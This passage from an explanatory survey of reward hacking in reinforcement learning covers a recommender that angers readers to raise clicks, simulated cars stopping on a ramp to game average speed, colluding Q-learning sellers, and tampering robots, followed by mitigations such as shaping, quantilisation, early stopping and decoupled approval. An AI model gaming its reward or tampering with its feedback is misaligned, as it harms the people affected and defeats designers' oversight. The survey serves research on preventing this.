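Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. They also thought that systems that only make recommendations to people can typically do little harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues almost the opposite in *Human Compatible* (2019).

Russell's example is the software that selects what people see on social media. If its objective is to maximize clicks, it can show people what they already like, but it can also change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable, and that such software may therefore learn to push users towards the extremes. It doesn't need to understand politics, because it only has to repeat whatever has led to clicks. Russell argues that an unintelligent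 algorithm can have an enormous effect if billions of people use it every day.

Scale also weakens the main limit on a learner without foresight. In a service that makes a billion recommendations a day, a one-in-a-million event happens a thousand times a day. Clicks come back within seconds, so the learner soon has the hundreds of rewarded examples it would need to form a habit.

Whether a learner without a world model learns to change people depends on how much later rewards count. Suppose a learner in a news app earns a reward of 1 for each click. A calm reader clicks on 30 per cent of balanced articles and 20 per cent of inflammatory ones. Each inflammatory article has a 10 per cent chance of making the reader permanently angry, and an angry reader clicks on 60 per cent of inflammatory articles.

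With a discount factor of 0, the learner shows calm readers balanced articles, because 0.3 is more than 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of balanced articles is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3, while an angry reader is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The value V of showing a calm reader inflammatory articles is then

V = 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × V),

which gives a V of about 3.9. This is more than 3, so the best policy is to make readers angry, although it loses clicks at first. The change occurs at a discount factor of about 0.77.

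A Q-learner can find this policy without any concept of anger, as long as its input distinguishes calm readers from angry ones and it tries both kinds of article. It credits later clicks to the article that changed the reader, just as credit moved back around the loop in the racing game. A bandit learner counts only the immediate click, so it will show inflammatory articles to readers who are already angry but has no incentive to make calm readers angry. Russell's argument therefore applies best to learners that count later rewards, and it still needs evidence that real recommenders behave this way.

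### Simulated traffic, epidemics and patients

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured how the damage changes as learners become more capable. They used PPO and two other model-free actor-critic methods to train agents in four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic simulator, it tightens, relaxes or keeps the social-distancing rules each day for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose simulator, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river.

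The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks. Some gave too little weight to one part of the true reward. Others replaced one quantity with another, such as commuting time with speed, and one measured speed only near a motorway junction. For each proxy they trained networks of different sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times as big as the smallest. True reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those it fell suddenly.

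The clearest sudden fall occurred where cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. If ten cars drive along the highway at 30 metres per second while one waits on the ramp, the average is 27.3. If the waiting car joins and everyone slows to 25, the average is 25. The proxy is therefore higher if the car stays on the ramp, even though its passengers never finish their commute. Smaller networks had their cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size made the cars they controlled stop on the ramp, which raised the average speed and greatly increased the average commute.

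Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. When they let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. More testing for infections gave the epidemic agent better information, but its true reward fell slightly.

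The traffic result is ordinary reward hacking, but the epidemic and glucose results are harder to classify. In the epidemic simulator, the proxy left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may resent restrictions before they see many cases. In the glucose simulator, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the researchers' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the extra insulin cost more than the prevented visits would have. Many patients would still prefer the safer treatment. In both cases the learner pursued its reward as intended, and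 whether the result counts as reward hacking depends on whether the designers should have included something else in the reward.

More capability did not always cause harm. In another version of Riverraid, the agent got its reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

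A designer could easily miss these failures, because in most of the settings the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together even when a policy had already gone wrong. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but each of their detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50. The evidence for sudden falls comes from few policies. Each detection task contained between 10 and 23 policies, which one of the researchers labelled as acceptable or problematic.

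*Correlated Proxies* retested the traffic, epidemic and glucose cases and found that they met its stricter definition of reward hacking. These simulators remain standard test cases. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the traffic and epidemic simulators, and its true reward for the epidemic includes political disruption. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) defines two different true rewards for each of the three simulators, which supports the view that the "true" reward partly reflects a designer's choice. All of this work was done in simulation, so it shows how a failure could arise on a road or in a hospital, but it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

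### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

A learner that sets prices can do what its owner wants at customers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learners sell competing products in a simulated market. In each period, each seller chooses one of 15 prices, customers respond, and each seller receives its profit as its reward. A seller's state consists of the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states, and each Q-table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The sellers cannot communicate, and they start with no knowledge of the market.

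Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π̄ is the average profit per seller after training. The competitive profit, πᴺ, is what each earns when neither could do better in that period by changing its own price, and πᴹ is what each would earn if the two acted as a monopoly. Competition gives a Δ of 0 and perfect collusion a Δ of 1. The Q-learners reached between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on their settings. In the configuration that the researchers examined most closely, two sellers reached 85 per cent, three reached 64 and four reached 56.

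Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by forcing one trained seller to cut its price for one period. The other seller cut its own price in response, and over the next five to seven periods both returned to the old level. The cut left the first seller worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit. The researchers interpreted this pattern as punishment, which economists regard as the mark of real collusion. A Q-table can hold such a strategy without any model of the rival, because its entry for a low price includes the low profits that usually follow.

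Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and again found high prices. The cost of a product was 1, the competitive price about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The trained sellers charged about 1.78 on average, so buyers paid roughly 20 per cent more than under competition.

But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute that punishment explains this. They stopped all learning and forced one seller to raise its price instead of cutting it. The other seller cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did when undercut. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same place, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. They also matched the sellers with a scripted rival that keeps its price high until it is undercut, then charges the competitive price for ever.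 Of the 2,048 sellers, 77 per cent undercut this rival within four periods.

The high prices were not even the best response to the other seller. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of the pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a seller that followed the best long-term plan while its partner's strategy stayed fixed would have earned 17.5 per cent more on average. The sellers never found these plans because they had stopped exploring, like the learners that stay at an inferior source of reward. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs until their behaviour stabilised, as in the original study, and the available gain was still 10.4 per cent.

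Calvano and colleagues argued against a purely mechanical explanation because, after a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. That seems strange for a system that simply drifts back to its usual prices. The response to a price rise is strong evidence for the mechanical explanation, but it isn't conclusive, since a strict punishment rule could react to any departure from the usual price. Which explanation is right matters for the law, but buyers pay the higher price either way.

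Other learners may develop real punishments for sellers that deviate from high prices. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a faster model-free actor-critic method with continuous prices. In 36 per cent of the tests, the sellers kept prices above the competitive level and could not profit by deviating for one period. Frick also notes that deep reinforcement learning is often unstable, and there is no general guarantee that such sellers will settle on a useful policy.

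The pricing experiments support one part of the case that such learners can do only limited harm. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers with others from different training runs, the gap between the competitive price and the price charged shrank by 80 per cent. When Calvano and colleagues did the same but let the sellers keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then regained most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The learners did not bring a general scheme for collusion to their new partners, but they could learn to collude again with further training.

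### Would this happen in a real market?

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that these experiments provide little evidence about the risk of cartels. They object that Q-learners learn far too slowly to be useful to a firm, and that both firms have to commit to the same algorithm, settings and starting time even though another pricing rule would earn more. To them, such close coordination suggests that the firms would need an explicit agreement.

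The objection about time is strong against the original method. Training took an average of 850,000 periods in one typical configuration, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. Exploration alone would deter most firms. After 100,000 periods, or more than eleven years, a seller in the configuration that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely still explores about 67 per cent of the time. Frick's method needs about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years. Training in a simulator would avoid the wait, but the results with new partners suggest that much of what the sellers learned there would not transfer.

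The objection about identical software is weaker, because competing firms could end up with the same algorithm without any agreement among themselves. They often buy pricing software from an outside vendor, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out that the vendor then makes the design choices for all of them. It also cites a theoretical result that the vendor's most profitable design raises the industry's profit and leaves consumers worse off.

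This kind of harm does not require reinforcement learning. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler programs can also end up charging high prices. These programs estimate demand with a flawed statistical model and then choose the price that looks best. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison of Q-learners that had no memory of past prices. Learners that were told what every price would have earned reached competitive prices, while those that saw only the result of their own choice reached higher ones. Evidently, prices can rise without any strategy because learners fail to learn what other prices would earn.

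Whether such learners harm buyers can depend on the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), simulated Q-learning sellers achieved about 60 per cent of the price increase that full collusion would bring at one end of the range of markets. Towards the other end, they gained only 30 to 40 per cent of the extra profit from full collusion, and consumers benefited as well. The paper concludes that algorithms come closer to competitive outcomes when they compete on more than price.

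The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. According to Frick's summary, margins rose by almost a third over about two years where two nearby competitors had both adopted pricing software, and did not change significantly where only one had. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also cites a study of Amazon sellers whose repricing patterns were consistent with collusion. These findings indicate that pricing software can harm buyers. They do not show that a reinforcement learner was responsible, because firms rarely disclose how their software works.

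The same applies to RealPage, a company whose software helps American landlords set rents. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) repeats an estimate that the software added $3.8 billion a year to rents. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the US Department of Justice reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and a federal court allowed a group of states to pursue claims against RealPage and three landlords. *Learning to Charge More* says that the American cases on pricing algorithms have so far rested on agreements between firms. They concern whether competitors cooperated through software, not whether software learned to collude by itself.

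The simulated sellers were rewarded for profit, which is also what a firm would want from them, so they did not hack their reward. They caused harm because the reward left out customers' interests. The harm in the petrol and rental markets may have the same cause, but nobody has shown that trial-and-error learning produced it.

### Recommendation systems

Some recommendation systems use the algorithms that Russell's argument requires. In 2010 Lihong Li and colleagues described a bandit learner that chose news stories for the front page of Yahoo. In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a version of REINFORCE that recommended videos on YouTube from a catalogue of millions. The YouTube learner counted later rewards as well as immediate ones, so it could in principle be rewarded for changing what a user wanted to watch. It also kept track of each user with a recurrent network,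 so it may have learned something like a model of its users.

Many other systems use a network to estimate how likely a user is to like, share or reply to each post, then rank posts by a weighted sum of these estimates, with fixed weights. The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 works this way. Such a system can optimize a badly chosen measure just as persistently as a reinforcement learner, but it does not learn by trial and error which posts will change the user.

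YouTube's use of watch time is a common example of the problem. Pan and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that YouTube harmed user satisfaction by overemphasising watch time. YouTube began to favour watch time in 2012, years before Google's engineers described the REINFORCE system. The example is good evidence that a poor measure can cause harm, but it does not show that a model-free learner caused the harm.

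Pan and colleagues also cite an audit that linked YouTube's recommendations to extreme political content. Later work suggests a smaller effect. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked what American volunteers watched in 2020 and found that most views of extremist channels came from a small group of people who already held resentful attitudes. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended such videos to anyone else. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so the study does not show what effect they had before then.

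Experiments on other platforms have found that feed ranking affects what people see, but has smaller or no effects on what they believe. During the 2020 American election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change measurably. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's ranking showed users more angry posts about political opponents than a chronological feed did, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed how often people on X saw posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. Within ten days, this moved feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

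Two points is a small change for one person, but it would matter if it lasted and applied to an entire electorate. Still, these studies compared whole feeds or altered them deliberately. None isolated the effect of a reinforcement learner or showed that one had learned to get more reward by changing its users.

American courts have considered whether platforms are legally responsible for what their software recommends. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court decided that recommending content from the Islamic State did not make platforms liable for aiding one of the group's attacks. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old girl to proceed, because it regarded TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge as the company's own speech. Neither decision depended on how the software had learned to make its recommendations.

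Russell's mechanism therefore remains plausible for learners that count later rewards, and the news app shows that it requires no foresight. There is much stronger evidence that ranking by engagement can favour material users do not value, which is a problem with the measure itself.

### Harm while the learner explores

A learner can cause harm even if its reward is perfect, because it has to try actions before it knows what they do. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an agent that can learn about tigers by buying a tiger or by buying a book about them. A learner with relevant knowledge can tell which is safer. A tabular Q-learner that starts with an empty table has no such knowledge, so it can learn that buying a tiger is dangerous only by buying one.

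In a video game, a learner whose experiment goes badly loses a few points or a life. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot helicopter may crash into the ground, and that a badly chosen action may leave a machine in a state it cannot recover from. The harm occurs even if the learner would never repeat the action.

The usual way of exploring makes the harm worse, because a Q-learner that picks a random action on a fixed share of its steps ignores its Q-values on those steps. An insulin controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. If it explores on 1 per cent of them and one in ten of the available doses is dangerous, it will give a dangerous dose about once every three and a half days. It will continue at the same rate after a hundred accidents, even though its Q-values for those doses are now very low. Softmax exploration would choose those doses less often as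 their values fell, but the learner would still have to cause some accidents to learn those values.

Amodei and colleagues warn that exploration strategies which follow one coherent policy for a long time could do more damage than random actions. A learner flying a helicopter can usually move the controls at random for a tenth of a second without crashing, but if it tests a downward course for ten seconds, it may hit the ground.

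Most learners in this field train in simulators, so their experiments harm nobody. Live exploration is more common where a single mistake seldom does much harm, as in choosing a headline. There the learner spreads many small experiments over a large number of people. The same method would be reckless in an intensive care unit, where one mistake could kill a patient.

### What sets the size of the harm

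When harm builds up steadily, the total is roughly the number of people affected, times the daily harm to each person, times the number of days before someone stops it. A pricing program that overcharges a million customers by 10 cents a day costs them $100,000 a day. The total is about $3 million if someone stops the program after a month and $73 million if that takes two years, even if the program never becomes more capable.

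Reach matters partly because one policy may run in many places at once. A technician can repair a fault in one delivery robot, but if ten thousand robots share a faulty policy, all of them may fail in the same situation. The pricing results suggest one exception, since a policy that depends on its training partner can lose its effect elsewhere.

Discovering reward hacking late is worse when nobody can reverse the damage. A firm can refund an overcharge if it knows who paid it. Nobody can undo a fatal dose of insulin, and if a feed has changed a reader's political views, changing the feed may not change them back. When harm is irreversible, the first accident can matter more than the average daily harm, so a learner may be too dangerous to deploy even if it has never hacked its reward.

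Fast feedback lets a learner find an exploit within hours, but it can also give an observer enough data to notice the change. Problems arise when the reward arrives quickly and the harm appears slowly. For example, a click takes a second, while a lasting change in what a person believes may take months to measure, so the learner may receive millions of rewards before there is any useful evidence of harm.

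The harm depends largely on whether someone measures the true outcome separately from the reward. In the traffic simulator, a city official who saw only the average speed would conclude that the larger network had improved traffic. Pan and colleagues note that in applications such as traffic and epidemic control, people may observe the true reward only occasionally or not at all. A firm whose pricing program colludes has even less reason to check for harm, because its profits have risen and the loss falls on its customers. Outside auditors can also miss the harm. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a simulation in which an audit of Q-learning sellers missed high prices because the auditor did not know the sellers' true costs, and the prices would have been competitive if those costs had been higher.

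## What prevents or limits the exploitation?

A learner adopts a shortcut only if the reward function rewards it, training pushes the policy towards it, the feedback confirms it, and the update makes the policy repeat it. Researchers have proposed remedies for each step. Most come with a proof, but the proofs rest on assumptions that a designer often cannot check.

### Bonuses that cancel out

The halfway bonus in the racing game created a loop because the learner could collect it, turn back and collect it again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a form of bonus without this flaw, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

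F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the halfway mark has a potential of 1, every other position has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. Reaching the mark gives a reward of 0.99. Turning back on the next step gives a reward of −1, which discounting changes to −0.99, so the round trip gives a total reward of 0.

The bonuses cancel along any other path too. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

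[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In an endless run, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If runs do end, the designer can set the potential of every end state to 0. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy because no policy chooses where it starts. Subtracting the same number from every policy's return cannot change which policy is best.

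Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may cause a worse policy to earn the most reward, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that earns a bonus each time it gets the ball. These bonuses can add up to more than the reward for scoring. With a potential of 1 while the robot has the ball, losing the ball would cancel the bonus for getting it.

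For a Q-learner, these bonuses have the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives the bonuses with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value in state s. Given the same experience, the two update their Q-values by the same amounts. They also choose actions in the same way under the usual rules, since Φ(s) shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state equally. The potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each state. A bad guess leaves the best policy unchanged but can make learning very slow. Wiewiora notes that if the initial Q-values are too low, the time needed to find a goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

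Shaping cannot repair a wrong reward, because it preserves the best policy under that reward. In CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon scored more than finishing the race, and adding any potential would not change that. The theorem also does not guarantee that a learner reaches the best policy. Metoyer's reward for relieving needs has almost the same form as a shaping reward, with Φ equal to minus the drive and the factor γ left out. Yet PPO rarely learned the task when the agent could reset its needs at will.

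### Choosing at random among good states

A learner that maximises observed reward tends to seek out faulty readings, because an inflated reading is likely to be the highest one. The quantilising agents in the grid experiment by Everitt and colleagues are less prone to this because they choose at random among the good options, an idea Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Everitt and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly these agents can do.

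Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one of 1,000 states is corrupt, with a high observed reward but a true reward of 0. Suppose also that high rewards are common enough that at most half the states have a reward below 0.5, at most 90 per cent have one below 0.9, and so on. The agent randomly picks a state whose observed reward is at least 0.968 and stays there. At least 32 states meet this threshold, so the chance of picking the corrupt one is at most 1 in 32. Any other choice earns at least 0.968 per step. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least about 0.94 per step, so its regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

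In general, if at most q of N states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/N), and the average regret in the long run is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

The guarantee weakens quickly as the share of corrupt states grows. The limit is 0.06 when 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, 0.19 at 1 per cent and 0.53 at 10 per cent.

Ordinary random exploration does not give the protection that quantilisation does. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment with one sound state and one corrupt state that appears slightly better. The agent has many actions, and all but one lead to the corrupt state. With 100 actions, a random action reaches the sound state only 1 per cent of the time. A quantilising agent chooses randomly between the two states instead of among the actions, so it picks the sound state half the time.

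The proof also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other and can stay in any state. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition typically fails outside toy problems. Their own grid broke the condition on plentiful rewards, since most of its tiles gave only 0.1. They also define a version of the agent for environments where it has to keep moving. This version has to find policies that earn their reward in separate sets of states, because many high-scoring policies might otherwise collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Finding them requires an estimate of the value of every fixed policy. They call this version unsuitable for practical use.

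### Stopping early

Training on a flawed proxy often helps at first and does damage later. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The researchers generated many small environments, including grids and random networks of states, and made proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward. As they optimised the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

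They explain this pattern with geometry. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's return rises as its point moves in that direction. Training starts by moving the point along the proxy reward's direction, which also raises the true return if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, which may lower the true return.

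Suppose the designer knows that the two directions differ by at most an angle θ. If the point now moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the true reward's direction could be as much as φ + θ away from the movement. Once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the true return may be falling. The designer cannot see the true return but can see how fast the proxy return rises, which depends on φ. Training should therefore stop when

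(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (steepest possible rate of gain).

If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops once the proxy return rises at less than half its steepest possible rate.

The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it usually stops before the actual true reward has peaked, because it is designed to prevent a fall for every true reward within the angle θ. The average loss was between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment, and was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

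If the designer's limit on θ is too small, Karwowski and colleagues warn, the policy may end up as bad as one trained without the rule. Estimating θ takes some access to the true reward, such as expert judgement. The experiments also computed policies from the known rules of each environment, so they did not test the method on a learner that works by trial and error. Stopping early can preserve good behaviour only if the learner acquires it at some point in training, and the learner in the racing game goes from random play to the loop without ever becoming a good racer.

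### Staying close to trusted behaviour

A proxy tends to fail in unfamiliar situations. Average speed is a fair measure of traffic as long as cars behave roughly as people drive them, and people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. *Correlated Proxies* therefore proposes penalising a learner for leaving the range of situations that a trusted policy visits. It proves that

Δ_true ≥ (1/r) × [Δ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

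Δ_true and Δ_proxy are the new policy's improvements over the trusted policy in true and proxy reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the trusted policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards under the trusted policy. The term χ² measures how far the new policy differs from the trusted one. It is calculated by dividing how often the new policy visits each combination of state and action by how often the trusted policy does, averaging this ratio over the new policy's experience, and subtracting 1.

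For example, if r is 0.8 and the environment has only two situations, a new policy that raises the share of one situation from 10 to 20 per cent makes the square root 0.2. Any gain in the proxy above 0.2 standard deviations then guarantees a true improvement. If the policy raises the share from 1 to 50 per cent, the guarantee requires a proxy gain of about 3 standard deviations. If the new policy does something that the trusted policy never does, there is no guarantee.

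Developers of language models commonly use a simpler penalty, which compares only the probabilities of individual actions. This can miss a large change that builds up from small ones. If an insulin controller gives slightly less than the trusted dose each time, each decision incurs little penalty, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a true improvement in general. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot whose whole response counts as a single action.

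The method trains a second network to distinguish the learner's experience from the trusted policy's, so that it can penalise the situations as well. It deducts more from the reward when the network can tell the two apart more easily, and PPO trains on the remaining reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. In the tomato task, a robot can stand in a spot where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

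| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In this version of the glucose task, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, the reverse of what Pan and colleagues describe. In all four tasks, the penalty on states and actions turned a severe drop in true reward into an improvement. In the epidemic task, though, the improvement was only about a tenth of that from training on the true reward.

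These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well would have less need for a proxy. The theory recommends a strength, but it depends on the correlation r, and estimating r also requires some knowledge of the true reward.

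A penalty for moving away from a trusted policy sometimes fails at every strength. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, compared three finished policies in each of four grid worlds: a trusted one, one that hacked its reward and one trained on the true reward. They checked whether any penalty strength would rank the policy trained on the true reward highest. In a world with rocks and diamonds, none did in any of 10 runs. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable strength existed in 40 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on how they built the policies and measured the distance between them. If the best policy is as far from the trusted one as the hack is, a penalty that rules out the hack can rule out the best policy too.

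### Judging an action the learner did not take

An ordinary learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so a fault there corrupts all its evidence about that reward. Everitt and colleagues show that a learner can work out the true rewards if it also receives reports about each state from other states. One report is enough if it comes from a state that the designers know to be sound. Otherwise, if at most q states are corrupt, reports from more than 2q states are enough, because the correct reports then outnumber the false ones. For example, a robot whose reward may be inflated in the shower could ask somebody in the kitchen what the shower's true reward is.

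Decoupled approval applies a similar idea to single actions. At each step, Uesato and colleagues' learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first and asks its supervisor to score the second. The update then changes the probability of only the second action.

Suppose a robot tidies or tampers with equal probability. The supervisor gives tidying a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the robot receives. An ordinary approval learner receives 1 for tidying and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the action the robot asks about is independent of the one it takes, so tampering adds an average of 5 to both scores. Tidying then averages 6 and tampering 5, so the robot learns to tidy.

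Uesato and colleagues tested decoupling in REALab. It reduced the share of episodes with tampering from 18 to 6 per cent for the PPO learner, which matched the rate of the Q-learner with a secure reward. The PPO learner's average true return was 13.7, about the same as before. For approval Q-learning, tampering fell from 26 to 12 per cent, and the return rose from 9.5 to 11.9. The approval Q-learner needs an extra correction because it requests scores for its highest-valued action more often than for the others, so corrupted scores change some Q-values faster than others. Without this correction, it tampered in 19 per cent of episodes.

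The proof assumes that tampering changes the scores of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own score. If tampering added 10 only to its own score, the robot in the example would see an average of 5 for tampering and 1 for tidying. A robot that tampered on 1 per cent of steps would see only 0.1 for tampering and still learn to tidy. The method fails here once the robot tampers more than 10 per cent of the time, so it offers some protection as long as tampering starts out rare.

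The supervisor also has to judge the long-term consequences of an action that the agent did not take. In the experiments, a network trained on secure rewards made these judgments over roughly 100 million steps. People could not supply nearly that much feedback, and they would make mistakes. Decoupling does not correct mistaken approval, so a supervisor fooled by a claw in front of a camera would still reward it.

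### Checking an experience before learning from it

Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) lets the reward reach the learner but checks each surprising experience before adding it to the training data. Opryshko and colleagues built it around two model-free methods, a variant of DQN and the actor-critic method TD3. Besides Q-values, the system learns a reward model, R̂, which predicts the reward for each action in each state.

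One of their tasks, Box Moving, shows the procedure. The designers want the agent to move a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom of the board pays 5 points, and collecting them repeatedly moves the box down. When the agent first receives the 5 points, the reward differs from the prediction, which triggers a check. The system makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It then simulates what each copy would do from the start of the task and scores the result as

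Ĝ = R̂(s₀,a₀) + γR̂(s₁,a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁,aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ,aₙ).

The scoring uses the reward model and Q-values from before the new experience. The copy that trained on the 5 points returns to collect more points, but the old reward model assigns them no reward, so this copy scores lower than the other. The system then discards the experience and restarts the episode. If the first copy had scored at least as well as the second, the agent would have kept the experience and learned from it.

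Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid worlds and three tasks with simulated bodies, running each 10 times. In one of the simulated-body tasks, a robot arm meant to reach for a target could earn a one-time bonus of 50 by holding still in a certain spot for 15 steps. The ordinary learners hacked their rewards. In all seven tasks, MCVL's final performance was close to that of a learner trained on the true reward. MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train on the simulated bodies.

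Looking only one update ahead did not work, because by the time a single update changes the policy, the Q-values and the reward model already favour the exploit. In Box Moving, the system therefore trains each copy for 500 steps before comparing them. Replacing a suspicious reward with a large penalty worked less well than discarding the experience.

The check may matter less than these results suggest. Opryshko and colleagues also removed it, froze the reward model after its initial training, and trained the learner on the model's predictions. This learner matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The check helped most clearly in Absent Supervisor, where the version without it performed far worse. In a tomato-watering task, MCVL worked only when the simulation tracked the real state of the tomatoes, which the agent's observations could misrepresent.

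MCVL needs initial data without any hacking, and with none it did no better than the ordinary learner. Random play supplied this data for the simulated bodies, where the exploits were hard to find by accident. For the grid worlds, the data came from versions of the tasks without the exploit, which a designer can build only after discovering the exploit. The check also requires a way to predict what each copy would do, so the system as a whole is not model-free, even though the learner is. Most experiments used the environment's real rules for these predictions, although a learned model was sufficient in Box Moving.

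If the score is always within ε of the true return, an accepted experience can make the forecast policy worse by at most 2ε, because each of the two scores may be off by ε. But nothing ensures that ε is small, and the limit applies to one experience at a time, so small losses could add up. Opryshko and colleagues also point out that MCVL would not have stopped the boat in CoastRunners. If the reward model has already learned that hitting targets is rewarded, a policy of circling through them gets a high score.

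### Measuring, watching and pricing

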